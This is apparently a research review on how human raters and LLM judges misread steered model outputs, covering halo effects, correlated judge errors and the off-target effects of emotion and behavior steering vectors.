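The surest way to detect illusory halo is to keep the text fixed and change only what the rater believes about it. Haverals and Martin (2026) did this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people compared pairs and chose the passage that better matched the named style. One group saw no authorship labels, another saw correct ones, and a third saw swapped ones.

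Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels, the figure fell to 47.8%, and when GPT-4's passage was labeled human-written, it rose to 61.5%. The passages were the same in the last two conditions, so they cannot explain the difference of 13.7 percentage points. The stated authorship affected people's choices even though they were asked only which passage was closer to, say, a sonnet or Cockney speech, not which was better literature or more original.

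Unlike a family theme, a label is not part of the text, so an experimenter can leave it off. But a steered text may itself contain clues that a machine wrote it. The linguists in *PILOT* associated machine authorship with placeholders where a name should be, generic content and misplaced formality. Some types of prompt produced more of these signs than others. If raters recognise such signs and mark machine writing down, a steering method could get lower kindness scores because its stories sound like a chatbot wrote them, even if the raters are blinded to the method.

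### Assertive answers and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, come closest to the problem with steered text because they varied the second attribute in the text itself. They prompted models to answer either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Other prompts asked for simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked factual and other errors in the answers, while separate groups rated overall quality, assertiveness and complexity.

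The prompts might have changed how many errors the answers really contained. The researchers therefore checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their own marks as an estimate of the truth. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors in general, and they missed more of them when the answer was assertive. With cautious answers, they got the direction of the change wrong. They found more factual errors than in answers written without a style prompt, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. (Both comparisons leave out answers that refused the request. The cautious prompt raised these from 3.5% to 24%, a large off-target effect in itself.)

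An evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that caution makes a model less accurate. The researchers admit that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were looking for. Still, rating only the target attribute could not have revealed the discrepancy, which appears only when someone checks accuracy using another method.

Crowdworkers estimated about the same number of factual errors when answers used more complex language, although the researchers found fewer errors in those answers. The crowdworkers therefore missed a real difference in accuracy, whereas in the other case they reported a difference in the wrong direction.

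An earlier part of the study may partly explain this. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide an answer is bad and then expect errors in it. Similarly, someone who likes a story from the first page may expect to find kindness in it.

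Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, close to the figures in *PILOT*. This correlation alone is as ambiguous as those figures, and Hosking and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the two influences the other. Their check on factual errors is much stronger evidence.

### LLM judges

In early tests, LLM judges' scores for different attributes correlated far more strongly than human scores did. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles for coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and consistency (whether the summary agrees with the article), among other criteria. A well-organised summary can get the facts wrong, so the two scores can differ. They correlated at 0.315 for human experts and 0.979 for GPT-4, which means GPT-4's second score added almost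 no information to its first.

Much of that probably came from the format. GPT-4 wrote all the scores in a single output, so the coherence score it had just written could influence the next one. The order of the scores mattered too. GPT-3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the experts' when it scored coherence first, and 0.368 when it scored coherence last. The human figure of 0.315 may also understate the true correlation, because the experts gave most summaries high marks for consistency, which left little room for the scores to vary.

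Stureborg and colleagues also found that GPT-4 preferred summaries with low perplexity, meaning text whose words a language model can easily predict. Summaries that GPT-4 rated highest for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 6.36 for those the experts rated highest. Among summaries given a score of 2, the averages were 8.15 for GPT-4 and 6.80 for the experts. Strong steering tends to make wording more unusual, so a judge with this preference could give a lower kindness score because of the wording, even when the character's behaviour is plainly kind.

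GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer work finds a milder problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with human raters on school essays. The judges' raw scores for different traits correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but most of that was true halo, since good writers tend to do well on several traits. The study therefore measured residual halo, the correlation that remains after a statistical model accounts for the quality of the essays. It averaged 0.264 for the judges and ranged from about 0.15 to 0.49. The human rater with the most residual halo had 0.26, about the same as the average judge.

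Even these numbers depend heavily on the statistical model. The same human raters had residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers fitted the model to human scores alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when they fitted it to human and judge scores together. They conclude that comparisons of halo between studies that use different statistical models or rating forms are uninterpretable, including the comparison they had planned. A judge's 0.979 in one study and another judge's 0.264 in the next are therefore not evidence that halo has shrunk by three quarters.

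A common precaution is to call the judge separately for each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs and cites research on human halo as the reason. Xenos and colleagues made separate calls for concept, relevance and fluency on *AxBench*. For emotions and personality traits, however, they asked for all three scores in one reply and told the judge not to let fluency and relevance affect the target score.

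Scoring each attribute in a separate call stops one score from influencing the next, but the text can still influence all of them. A judge asked only about kindness still reads about the grandmother, the kitchen table and the birthday cake. The experiment with authorship labels shows how strongly such a cue can affect the answer to a single question. The 13 AI models that Haverals and Martin tested chose GPT-4's passages 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. This 34.3-point difference was two and a half times the difference for humans. It persisted when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame was not the cause. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions of the stories, and the labels still shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

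### When people and judges agree

Evaluators usually defend an LLM judge by showing that its scores match human ones. Xenos and colleagues ran a careful human study of this kind on steered text. Each of the 23 raters saw a response on three successive screens and could not go back. The first screen showed only the response and asked about fluency. The second added the instruction and asked whether the response was on topic. The third named the concept and asked how much of it was present. Raters scored fluency before they knew the concept, so a missing concept could not lower the fluency score. The order protects less against the reverse effect, because a rater who has just judged a text garbled may give it a lower concept score.

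The raters and the judge ranked the five methods, including no steering, in the same order. They agreed less on individual responses, with a rank correlation of 0.548 for both the concept and relevance, and 0.194 for fluency. The researchers attribute the low fluency correlation to a ceiling effect, since raters gave 77% of the responses the top score, while the judge gave most of them the middle one. For the concept, different raters' scores for the same response matched exactly only 54.8% of the time, so no judge could have matched them closely.

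The researchers also had to change the instructions. *AxBench* reserves its top score for concepts with "stronger and more natural integration", and raters took this to mean that the concept should suit the topic. They marked down answers that mentioned fishing when the topic was something else, although steering toward fishing should produce such answers. In the new instructions, the researchers told raters to ignore whether the concept suited the topic and explained that someone might have inserted it deliberately.

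In this case, raters mixed two attributes, and the researchers noticed and tried to fix the problem in the instructions. Xenos and colleagues do not report scores under the old and new wording, so the size of the improvement is unknown. An instruction like this can also be written only after someone has noticed the second attribute, here the family theme in the stories.

Even much higher agreement would not show that the scores measure the target. Suppose that 55% of the variation in a person's kindness scores comes from features to which the judge responds in the same way, and that the remaining 45% is noise. If the same is true of the judge's scores, and the two sets of noise are unrelated, the scores correlate at 0.55, almost exactly the figure for the concept scores. What they share could be made up in different ways (these numbers are invented, and kindness and family themes are unrelated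 in the example):

| What the two sets of scores share | Person–judge correlation | Correlation of each with kindness | Correlation of each with family theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| kindness 55%, family theme 0% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| kindness 15%, family theme 40% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

In the second row, the person and the judge are both mostly measuring family content, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal the problem. They could also rank a set of steering methods identically and still both favor the method that adds the most mentions of grandmothers. The concepts in the human study were mostly subjects such as fishing, dog training or islands, which are usually visible in the words themselves. People and judges have to infer more to rate kindness, which leaves more room for them to rely on the same shortcut.

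Language models are likely to share people's shortcuts because they learned from human writing and developers often train them further on human ratings. But human raters can also share errors with one another. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* reports that independent raters in ten nursing homes agreed significantly even though their ratings showed halo and leniency. In the experiment with mismatched answers, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reached an agreement of 0.64 on factual errors, which the researchers call good, while marking down answers that were factually correct.

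Nor does a larger panel of judges solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine LLM judges on 1,000 items with known answers. If each judge's errors were independent of the others', nine judges would give nine independent votes. If the errors of any two judges correlate at $\bar{\phi}$ on average, the effective number of votes among $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

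The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of these shared mistakes came from answering "contradiction" too readily, although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of the items.

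The researchers could find those 51 items only because they had the right answers. Ratings of kindness in steered stories usually have no answer key, so if every judge mistook a story's family theme for kindness, their ratings would agree and the error would go unnoticed.

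## What happened when people rated every emotion and not only the target?

A rating form with several scales can at least record an unwanted change, even without an answer key. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (first published in *IEEE Access*, November 2025), researchers at the German Aerospace Center steered a model toward one of six emotions at a time and asked people to score every text for all six.

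The model, an uncensored version of Llama 3, answered 19 prompts such as "Come up with a fairy tale" and "Compare the quality of coffee and tea". For each prompt, the researchers steered it toward each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, adding the emotion's vector at every layer. This produced 48 texts per prompt, although the six at strength zero were identical.

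To qualify, each of the 190 raters had to recognise the main emotion in at least three of five passages. Each rater then received one prompt and read all its texts in random order, without being told which emotion was the target. They scored each text from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. Ten people read each text, so every average combines 190 readings but only 19 texts, and one unusual text can shift it noticeably.

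### The ratings

As steering strength increased from 0 to 0.35, ratings of the target emotion rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust, from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear, from 0.91 to 3.10 for anger and from 1.35 to 3.54 for sadness. Joy rose from 2.57 to a peak of 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.83. Surprise fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18. If people had rated only the target emotion, the results would have looked like five successes and one failure.

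The other scales complicate this. At a strength of 0.20, the average ratings were:

| Steered toward | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.20 | 2.48 |
| anger | 2.34 | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| disgust | 2.32 | 3.21 | 1.61 | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| fear | 1.25 | 0.93 | 2.53 | 1.91 | 1.05 |
| sadness | 1.08 | 0.61 | 1.40 | 2.92 | 1.25 |
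| surprise | 0.57 | 0.56 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.82 |

The same people rated the same text six times, and the first row shows the average of those ratings. For each of these emotions, the group's average rating varied by at most 0.23 across the six rounds, so inconsistent scoring alone cannot explain most of the differences in the table.

Steering toward anger also raised disgust and sadness. At a steering strength of 0.35, disgust rose by 1.98 points, nearly as much as anger (2.19). Steering toward fear was more selective. At a strength of 0.30, it raised fear by 3.65 points and sadness by 1.10, but anger and disgust by less than half a point each.

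Anger ratings were almost the same whether the researchers steered toward anger (2.34) or disgust (2.32). At 0.15 and 0.25, the disgust vector produced slightly more anger than the anger vector did. In the human part of their emotion study, Banayeeanzade and colleagues acted as raters and picked which of two texts expressed the target emotion more strongly. Raters who answered only that question about anger could have mistaken the disgust vector for an anger vector.

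Joy ratings also fell sharply whenever the target was one of the four unpleasant emotions. At a strength of 0.20, steering toward anger raised anger and lowered joy by 1.43 points each. At 0.05, steering toward disgust mainly made the texts less cheerful, lowering joy from 2.49 to 1.74 while disgust barely changed (0.75 to 0.78). The surprise vector had little apparent effect on surprise ratings, but it lowered joy from 2.54 to 0.90 at the highest strength.

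### What the effect sizes measure

The study's abstract reports that moderate steering amplifies the target emotions, "with the strongest effects for disgust" at 0.616. This figure does not measure the effect of turning up the disgust vector, although a reader could easily take it that way.

The researchers ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether average ratings differ between conditions by more than chance would explain, separately for each emotion scale. The effect size is partial eta squared:

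$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

$SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation in the ratings that goes with a factor, and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation in how individual raters responded to it. Each scale has three effect sizes:

| Emotion rated | Which emotion was the target | Steering strength | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
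| disgust | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| fear | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| joy | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| sadness | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| surprise | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

For disgust, the 0.616 measures how much disgust ratings differ between the six target emotions, averaged over all strengths. The 0.291 measures how much they change with strength, averaged over all six targets, including joy. The 0.238 measures how far the change with strength depends on which emotion was the target. (The three are not shares of one total, since each has its own error term, and here they add up to more than 1.)

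Targeted control means that disgust rises with strength when disgust is the target and not otherwise, so the interaction is the most directly relevant figure. The 0.616 is still informative, because all six conditions start from the same unsteered text and any difference between them must come from steering. But none of the three figures depends on which vector belongs to which emotion, so swapping the labels on the anger and disgust vectors would leave all three unchanged.

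The anger and disgust vectors raised anger ratings by about the same amount over much of the range, even though all three effects on anger ratings are statistically significant. At 0.25, anger ratings had risen by 2.04 points with the anger vector and 1.97 with the disgust vector, a difference of 0.07. The two vectors differed much more in their effect on disgust ratings, which had risen by 3.79 points with the disgust vector and 1.87 with the anger vector.

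### Is the classifier more selective than people?

The researchers also scored the texts with a classifier, Jochen Hartmann's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base* (2022). As steering toward an emotion became stronger, the classifier's scores for the other emotions mostly stayed level or fell. The researchers conclude that the classifier is "highly selective", whereas people perceive emotions, especially unpleasant ones, as overlapping.

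Much of that contrast comes from the format of the scores. The classifier gives each text seven probabilities, one for each emotion and one for neutral, and they always sum to 1. Classifiers like this usually start with a raw score $z$ for each class and convert it with the formula

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose all seven raw scores are 0, so each class has a probability of 14%. Steering then raises the raw score for disgust to 5 and for anger to 3. The probability of disgust rises to 86%, but that of anger falls to 12%, even though the text now contains much more evidence of anger. Human ratings don't have to sum to a fixed total, so a rater can give the same text a 6 for both emotions. At the highest steering strength, the classifier's target score approached 0.9 to 1.0 for disgust, fear and joy, which left almost no probability for the other emotions.

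Steering toward anger produced an off-target effect in the classifier's scores as well as in people's ratings. The classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. People rated these texts higher on average for anger than for disgust at every steering strength, so they were more selective than the classifier on anger.

The averages also don't show that individual raters perceived both emotions at once. An average of 2.34 for anger and 1.58 for disgust could mean that most raters saw some of each, that some raters called a text angry and others called it disgusted, or that some of the 19 texts were angry and others disgusted. Anger scores in that condition varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.58 on a scale of 0 to 7. To choose between these explanations, the researchers would need to check whether the same rater gave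 the same text high scores for both emotions, but they report only averages.

Their main measure of agreement between people and the classifier excludes the off-target emotions. For each target emotion, they correlated the average human rating with the average classifier score across the eight strengths. The mean correlation over the six emotions was 0.776. (The human ratings are of the target emotion, although the abstract calls them "quality ratings".) For anger, the correlation was 0.758, even though the classifier scored the same texts far higher for disgust than for anger at the highest strength.

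*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) still uses this classifier, and measures steering mainly by the change in the probability it assigns to the target emotion. The study merges the seven classes into anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness, so disgust has no separate score. It adds GPT-5.5 as an independent judge, but asks that model for probabilities too.

### The comments behind the vectors

Some of the overlap between anger and disgust may have come from the data. The researchers computed their vectors from Reddit comments in *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a dataset with labels for 27 emotions. They reduced these to six using the dataset's official grouping, which puts annoyance and disapproval under anger. But the dataset's raters were given "Revulsion or strong disapproval" as the definition of disgust, so a strongly disapproving comment could end up in either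 group.

The comments are also short, from 3 to 30 tokens, and often rude. Demszky and colleagues removed the most offensive ones but kept vulgar ones, which they considered central to learning about negative emotions. Swear words are among the most typical words for both anger and annoyance. If the anger vector partly represents swearing or contempt, raters could reasonably read the resulting text as disgust. The classifier was trained partly on the same dataset, so it may have learned the same overlap between anger and disgust. The disgust it detected in the anger texts is therefore not fully independent support for the human ratings.

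The subtraction that produced the vectors leaves in something else as well. From the average activation for the target, the researchers subtracted the average of the other five emotions and neutral. Suppose that anger, disgust, fear and sadness share a direction $n$ for unpleasantness, and that each emotion also has a direction $u$ of its own. Three of the six categories subtracted from anger contain $n$, so

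$$v_{\text{anger}} = u_{\text{anger}} + \tfrac{1}{2}n - \tfrac{1}{6}\left(u_{\text{disgust}} + u_{\text{fear}} + u_{\text{sadness}} + u_{\text{joy}} + u_{\text{surprise}} + u_{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

Half of the shared unpleasantness remains in the vector, which also points slightly away from joy. Both would help explain why joy fell so quickly whenever the target was an unpleasant emotion.

There is good evidence that such a direction exists. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for the 27 emotions from the same comments in a related Llama model, subtracting only the neutral comments as a baseline. The main axis along which the vectors differed correlated at up to 0.89 with how pleasant or unpleasant the model rated each emotion.

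However, unpleasantness alone does not explain the link between anger and disgust, because steering toward fear hardly raised them. The same result counts against the simplest form of illusory halo, in which raters mark up every negative emotion once a text seems grim. Raters might still have a narrower habit of assuming that angry people are also disgusted.

The grouping may also explain the failure with surprise, since it combines surprise with confusion, curiosity and realization. A vector built from these comments might make a text sound more curious or more confused, and raters had no scale for either.

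### Changes in the text itself

The researchers define style as how something is said rather than what is said, and compare it to a filter that doesn't change the facts. In one of their published examples, however, steering also changes the content. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model writes about spaghetti, television and board games. Steered toward anger at 0.20, it writes about children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and a mother who does the laundry by hand. Steered toward sadness at 0.35, it also writes about a family that can't afford new clothes for the children.

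No one in the anger text loses their temper. A rater who gives it a high sadness score is probably describing it correctly, since the anger and sadness vectors both led the model to write about poverty, and raters had no scale for that. The instructions asked for the intensity that raters "would assign to the following text", so some may have scored the characters' feelings, others the narrator's tone, and others the anger they felt on the family's behalf.

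The same team had already seen a vector add unwanted content. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) steered an older model with a positive-sentiment vector derived from restaurant reviews and asked it about a typical family's day in 1980. The answer described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a varied dinner.

Strong steering also made the texts harder to understand. Comprehensibility fell from 5.91 to 4.10 with steering toward anger, from 5.79 to 4.11 with fear and from 5.83 to 2.77 with disgust. The headline disgust rating of 4.86 therefore comes from texts that people could barely follow. Most of the increase in disgust had happened by a steering strength of 0.25, where disgust was rated 4.54 and comprehensibility 4.66.

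As steering strength rose from 0.25 to 0.35, ratings of the other negative emotions in the disgust texts declined. Anger dropped from 2.97 to 2.50 and sadness from 2.12 to 1.20, so the ratings became more specific to disgust even as the texts deteriorated. This may be because the model had begun to repeat words for the emotion. Vocabulary became less varied at high strengths, and the decline was among the steepest for disgust and surprise. Konen and colleagues had seen their older model repeatedly use the word "sadly" to describe an elderly woman. A text that keeps repeating "disgusting" would score high for disgust and low for other emotions, even if it expressed little.

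People can recognise an emotion in very poor text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blind raters all agreed that steering between joy and anger had changed the tone as intended, although the angry outputs were mostly garbled profanity.

The German researchers recommend a strength of around 0.15 to keep texts readable. At that strength, the texts steered toward disgust scored higher for sadness (2.17) than for disgust (1.98), and they scored 1.81 for anger.

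### The vector, the text or the rater

Because the same people read the steered and unsteered versions in random order, the study gives good evidence that steering changed the whole profile of ratings and not only the target emotion. It cannot establish where the overlap arose, because the average ratings would look the same whether the anger vector contained disgust, the model wrote disgust into angry texts for other reasons, or raters inferred disgust from anger.

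One added condition could decide between them: a second anger vector without the part it shares with disgust. If $\hat{d}$ is the disgust vector scaled to length one, the new vector is

$$v' = v_{\text{anger}} - \gamma\,(v_{\text{anger}} \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

where $\gamma$ is the fraction of the shared part to remove, from 0 to 1. The researchers would adjust the strength until the new texts scored as high for anger as the old ones, and then compare the disgust ratings.

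In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) ran a similar test on Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli kept the words fixed so that only the delivery could change, and scored the recordings with an emotion classifier. Steering toward anger made the voice sound more happy than angry. The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise were very similar, and the anger vector resembled the surprise vector (0.60) almost as much as it resembled an anger vector computed from other speakers (0.65). Four random vectors of the same size hardly changed the emotion scores, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the happiness.

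Kuli then removed the direction the emotion vectors shared. Removing half of it raised the anger score from 0.184 to 0.288 and cut the happiness score from 0.334 to 0.162. Removing all of it reduced the anger score to 0.016, so the shared direction had also contributed to that score. When the target was surprise, removing even half worsened the surprise score.

The text study's result would be clearest if disgust ratings fell back to their unsteered level while anger stayed high. That would mean the disgust had come from the vector, because a rater who infers disgust from anger would still report it in equally angry texts. If disgust stayed high, the cause would be the model's writing or the raters, and researchers would need texts whose anger and disgust vary independently to tell which. If no steering strength brought anger back to its old level, the test would be inconclusive, as it was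 when Kuli removed the whole shared direction.

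## How much else changes when one behaviour is steered?

The emotion study had scales for six emotions, so its ratings could not show that the angry texts had shifted to the topic of poverty. A longer form would catch more of these changes, and Ong and colleagues used one with 67 behaviors. They steered toward each behavior in turn and measured the effect on the other 66.

### A form with 67 scales

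The behaviors range from empathy and humor to giving examples and making the smallest possible change to a piece of code. The researchers built a steering vector for each behavior from about 50 contrast pairs and tested it on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six groups, including coding problems, messages from upset users and creative writing. The variety matters because a behavior can change only where it has a chance to appear. For example, a model has little opportunity to calm a user down when asked to fix a sorting function.

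For each prompt, the model wrote four texts at each of five steering strengths. An LLM judge then scored all 20 texts for all 67 behaviors, in most cases from 1 to 4. The researchers fitted a straight line to each set of 20 scores, with steering strength on the horizontal axis. The slope of that line is

$$\hat{\beta}_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\, s_{jp}}{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})^2}$$

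Here $i$ is the steered behavior, $j$ is the scored behavior, $p$ is the prompt, $s_{jp}$ is the score of one text, and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average steering strength. The average slope over all prompts, $M_{ij}$, is one entry in what the researchers call a cross-effect matrix. The matrix has a row for every steered behavior and a column for every scored one.

Some vectors garble the text at lower strengths than others, so the researchers used a different range of strengths for each. To make the effects comparable, they multiplied each slope by the width of that range. For example, if the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04 and the slope is 5, the score changes by 0.4 points over the whole range.

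The experiment used two Gemma models and one Qwen model, with about 128,000 texts for each. Steering reliably changed the intended behavior for 52 of the 67 vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in the Qwen model. The results cover only these vectors.

In the smaller Gemma model, 33% of the pairs showed a statistically significant off-target effect, as did about half in the other two models. A typical vector therefore changed 22 to 33 behaviors besides its target. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control test, random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so disturbing the model does not by itself produce effects of this size.

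Some of the largest effects, all from the smaller Gemma model, were:

| Steered toward | Also changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| explaining policies clearly | initiative | +1.09 |
| driving toward a solution | giving examples | +1.04 |
| giving minimal answers | initiative | −0.90 |
| using analogies | simplicity for novices | +0.89 |
| explaining policies clearly | punchiness | −0.89 |

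The third row is hardly an off-target effect. The judge's instructions define a minimal answer as one that keeps to what the user asked, and initiative as going beyond it, so a text can't have much of both. The first row is different, because the definition of explaining a policy doesn't call for unrequested suggestions. Ong and colleagues checked whether pairs of behaviours that exclude each other were inflating the results. Such pairs made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs, so they don't explain why off-target effects are so common.

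### Fuller answers

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Some vectors make the model elaborate more, which raises initiative, example-giving and step-by-step teaching together and lowers punchiness, while others make it terse and have the opposite effect. A kindness vector that also made replies fuller could easily earn higher kindness scores, because an extra example and an offer of further help make it look as if more effort went into the reply.

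The judge might have created this pattern through a halo effect, giving any answer that looked thorough high marks on everything. To test this, the researchers had it score unsteered texts on the same 67 scales. If the judge was mixing up the behaviors, the scores for these texts should have risen and fallen together too, but the strongest shared pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance in those scores. Length differences explained at most 19% of the variance in the matrix, and the main pattern remained after the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

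This is good evidence that steering produced most of the pattern, though it doesn't rule out a halo effect entirely. Steering probably makes the texts vary much more in how elaborate they are, which is only partly a matter of length. A judge who favours elaborate answers would therefore have more to react to in the steered texts.

An evaluator who added one scale for elaboration would catch much of this but still miss many effects. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the main pattern.

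### What similar vectors predict

Measuring 67 behaviors takes a lot of work, so researchers often compare vectors instead. But even if the kindness and family vectors are at right angles, steering toward kindness may change the family theme.

In some pairs in the matrix, each behavior significantly affected the other. In 18% to 26% of those pairs, the two effects had opposite signs, meaning that steering toward one behavior increased the other, but steering toward the second decreased the first. Thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty are one such pair. Relying on a single similarity score is therefore unsafe, because it can't predict opposite effects within the same pair.

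A small example shows how later layers can produce such a pair. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, one for kindness and one for the family theme. The steering vectors are $v_k = (1, 0)$ and $v_f = (0, 1)$, with a similarity of zero. If $W$ stands for what the later layers do, they might turn the vectors into

$$W v_k = (1,\ 0.5), \qquad W v_f = (-0.3,\ 1)$$

Steering toward kindness would then increase the family theme half as much as it increases kindness, while steering toward families would make the characters less kind. A similarity of zero doesn't reveal either effect.

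In the three models, plain cosine similarity explained 1%, 6% and 19% of the variation in off-target effects. Adjusted versions did better in the Gemma models, but no version was best in all three. To know which version to use, a researcher would first have to measure the effects it was meant to predict.

Ong and colleagues proposed a forecast that follows the logic of the example. They estimated $W$ from unsteered text and trained a probe $r_j$, a simple linear formula that estimates the judge's score for behavior $j$ from the activations. The predicted effect of steering $i$ on $j$ is

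$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\ r_j \rangle$$

The forecast uses the steered behavior's vector and the scored behavior's probe, so it can change when the two behaviors swap roles. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it was right about whether the score would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of cases. Plain similarity was right in 66% to 75% of cases for its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods were within the range of chance. A high similarity is therefore a useful warning that another attribute may change, but a low similarity is much weaker evidence that it won't. In one smaller test, significant effects appeared at every level of similarity.

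The size of an effect depended more on which behavior the judge was scoring than on which behavior the researchers had steered. The scored behavior explained 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behavior. Some behaviors seem to shift under almost any steering, so an evaluator who can add only a few scales could start with those.

### Splitting the error into two parts

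A matrix describes a vector's average effects. To describe how far a single text has drifted, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) treats the text as a point whose coordinates are its scores for several attributes, each from 0 to 1. The paper studies prompts that ask a model to rewrite a text, but the same geometry applies to steering vectors.

Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the result the user wants and $\hat{z}$ the result the model produces. The steering error is the distance between the last two. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

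$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat{z})_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat{z})_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or fell short of the requested change, relative to the size of that request. Orthogonality measures how much of the actual change was in directions other than the one requested.

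Suppose a story scores 0.2 for kindness and 0.3 for family theme. The user wants kindness raised to 0.6 and the family theme left alone, but the rewritten story scores 0.5 and 0.6. Kindness falls 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.25. The unrequested change in family theme is 0.3 and the straight-line distance moved across both scores is 0.42, so orthogonality, the ratio of the two, is 0.71. Raters who scored only kindness would see three quarters of the requested increase but miss the equally large rise in family theme.

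Orthogonality is also the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so the typical rewrite in the study, at 0.71, was about 45 degrees away from the requested direction. The attributes were reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Larger Llama models were better at changing a text by the right amount, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter model to 0.455 for the 70-billion version. But the lowest median orthogonality was still 0.718. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed a similar trend. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

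That 0.718 reflects uneven results among the attributes the user named as well as off-target change, and most requests in the main test named three of the four attributes. If a user asks for 0.4 more kindness and 0.4 more humor but gets only the kindness, orthogonality is again 0.71, although nothing outside the request has changed.

Chang and colleagues provide clearer evidence from a narrower test. They asked a Llama model to change a text's reading difficulty but not its formality, and texts that became harder to read also became more formal. The median steering error was 0.535 for requests that went against this link, such as harder but less formal, and 0.404 for requests that followed it. The scores came from formulas based on features such as sentence length and parts of speech, so a rater's general impression cannot have caused the link.

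Telling the model not to change anything else helped a little in some versions of the prompt but did not solve the problem. Naming the unwanted attribute, as in "and no families", may work better, but the stories would still need checking.

The researchers also retrained a small Llama model to reduce the steering error for reading difficulty and formality. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but mean orthogonality was 0.147 before and 0.160 after. The earlier figure makes the original model look better than it was, because the model had copied 13% of the texts unchanged, and a copied text can't change in other attributes. Retraining also reduced the gap in orthogonality between requests that followed the usual link between the two attributes and requests that went against it, from 0.114 to 0.005. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to control the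 attributes more independently. But most of the gap closed because requests that followed the link got worse, going from 0.216 to 0.322, while those that went against it improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

### Nervous and careless

Personality traits allow a closer look at what a given similarity means in practice. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine similarity of 0.601. The researchers steered a Qwen model with the nervous vector alone, and an LLM judge scored the responses for both traits from 0 to 100:

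| Steering strength | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 18.2 |

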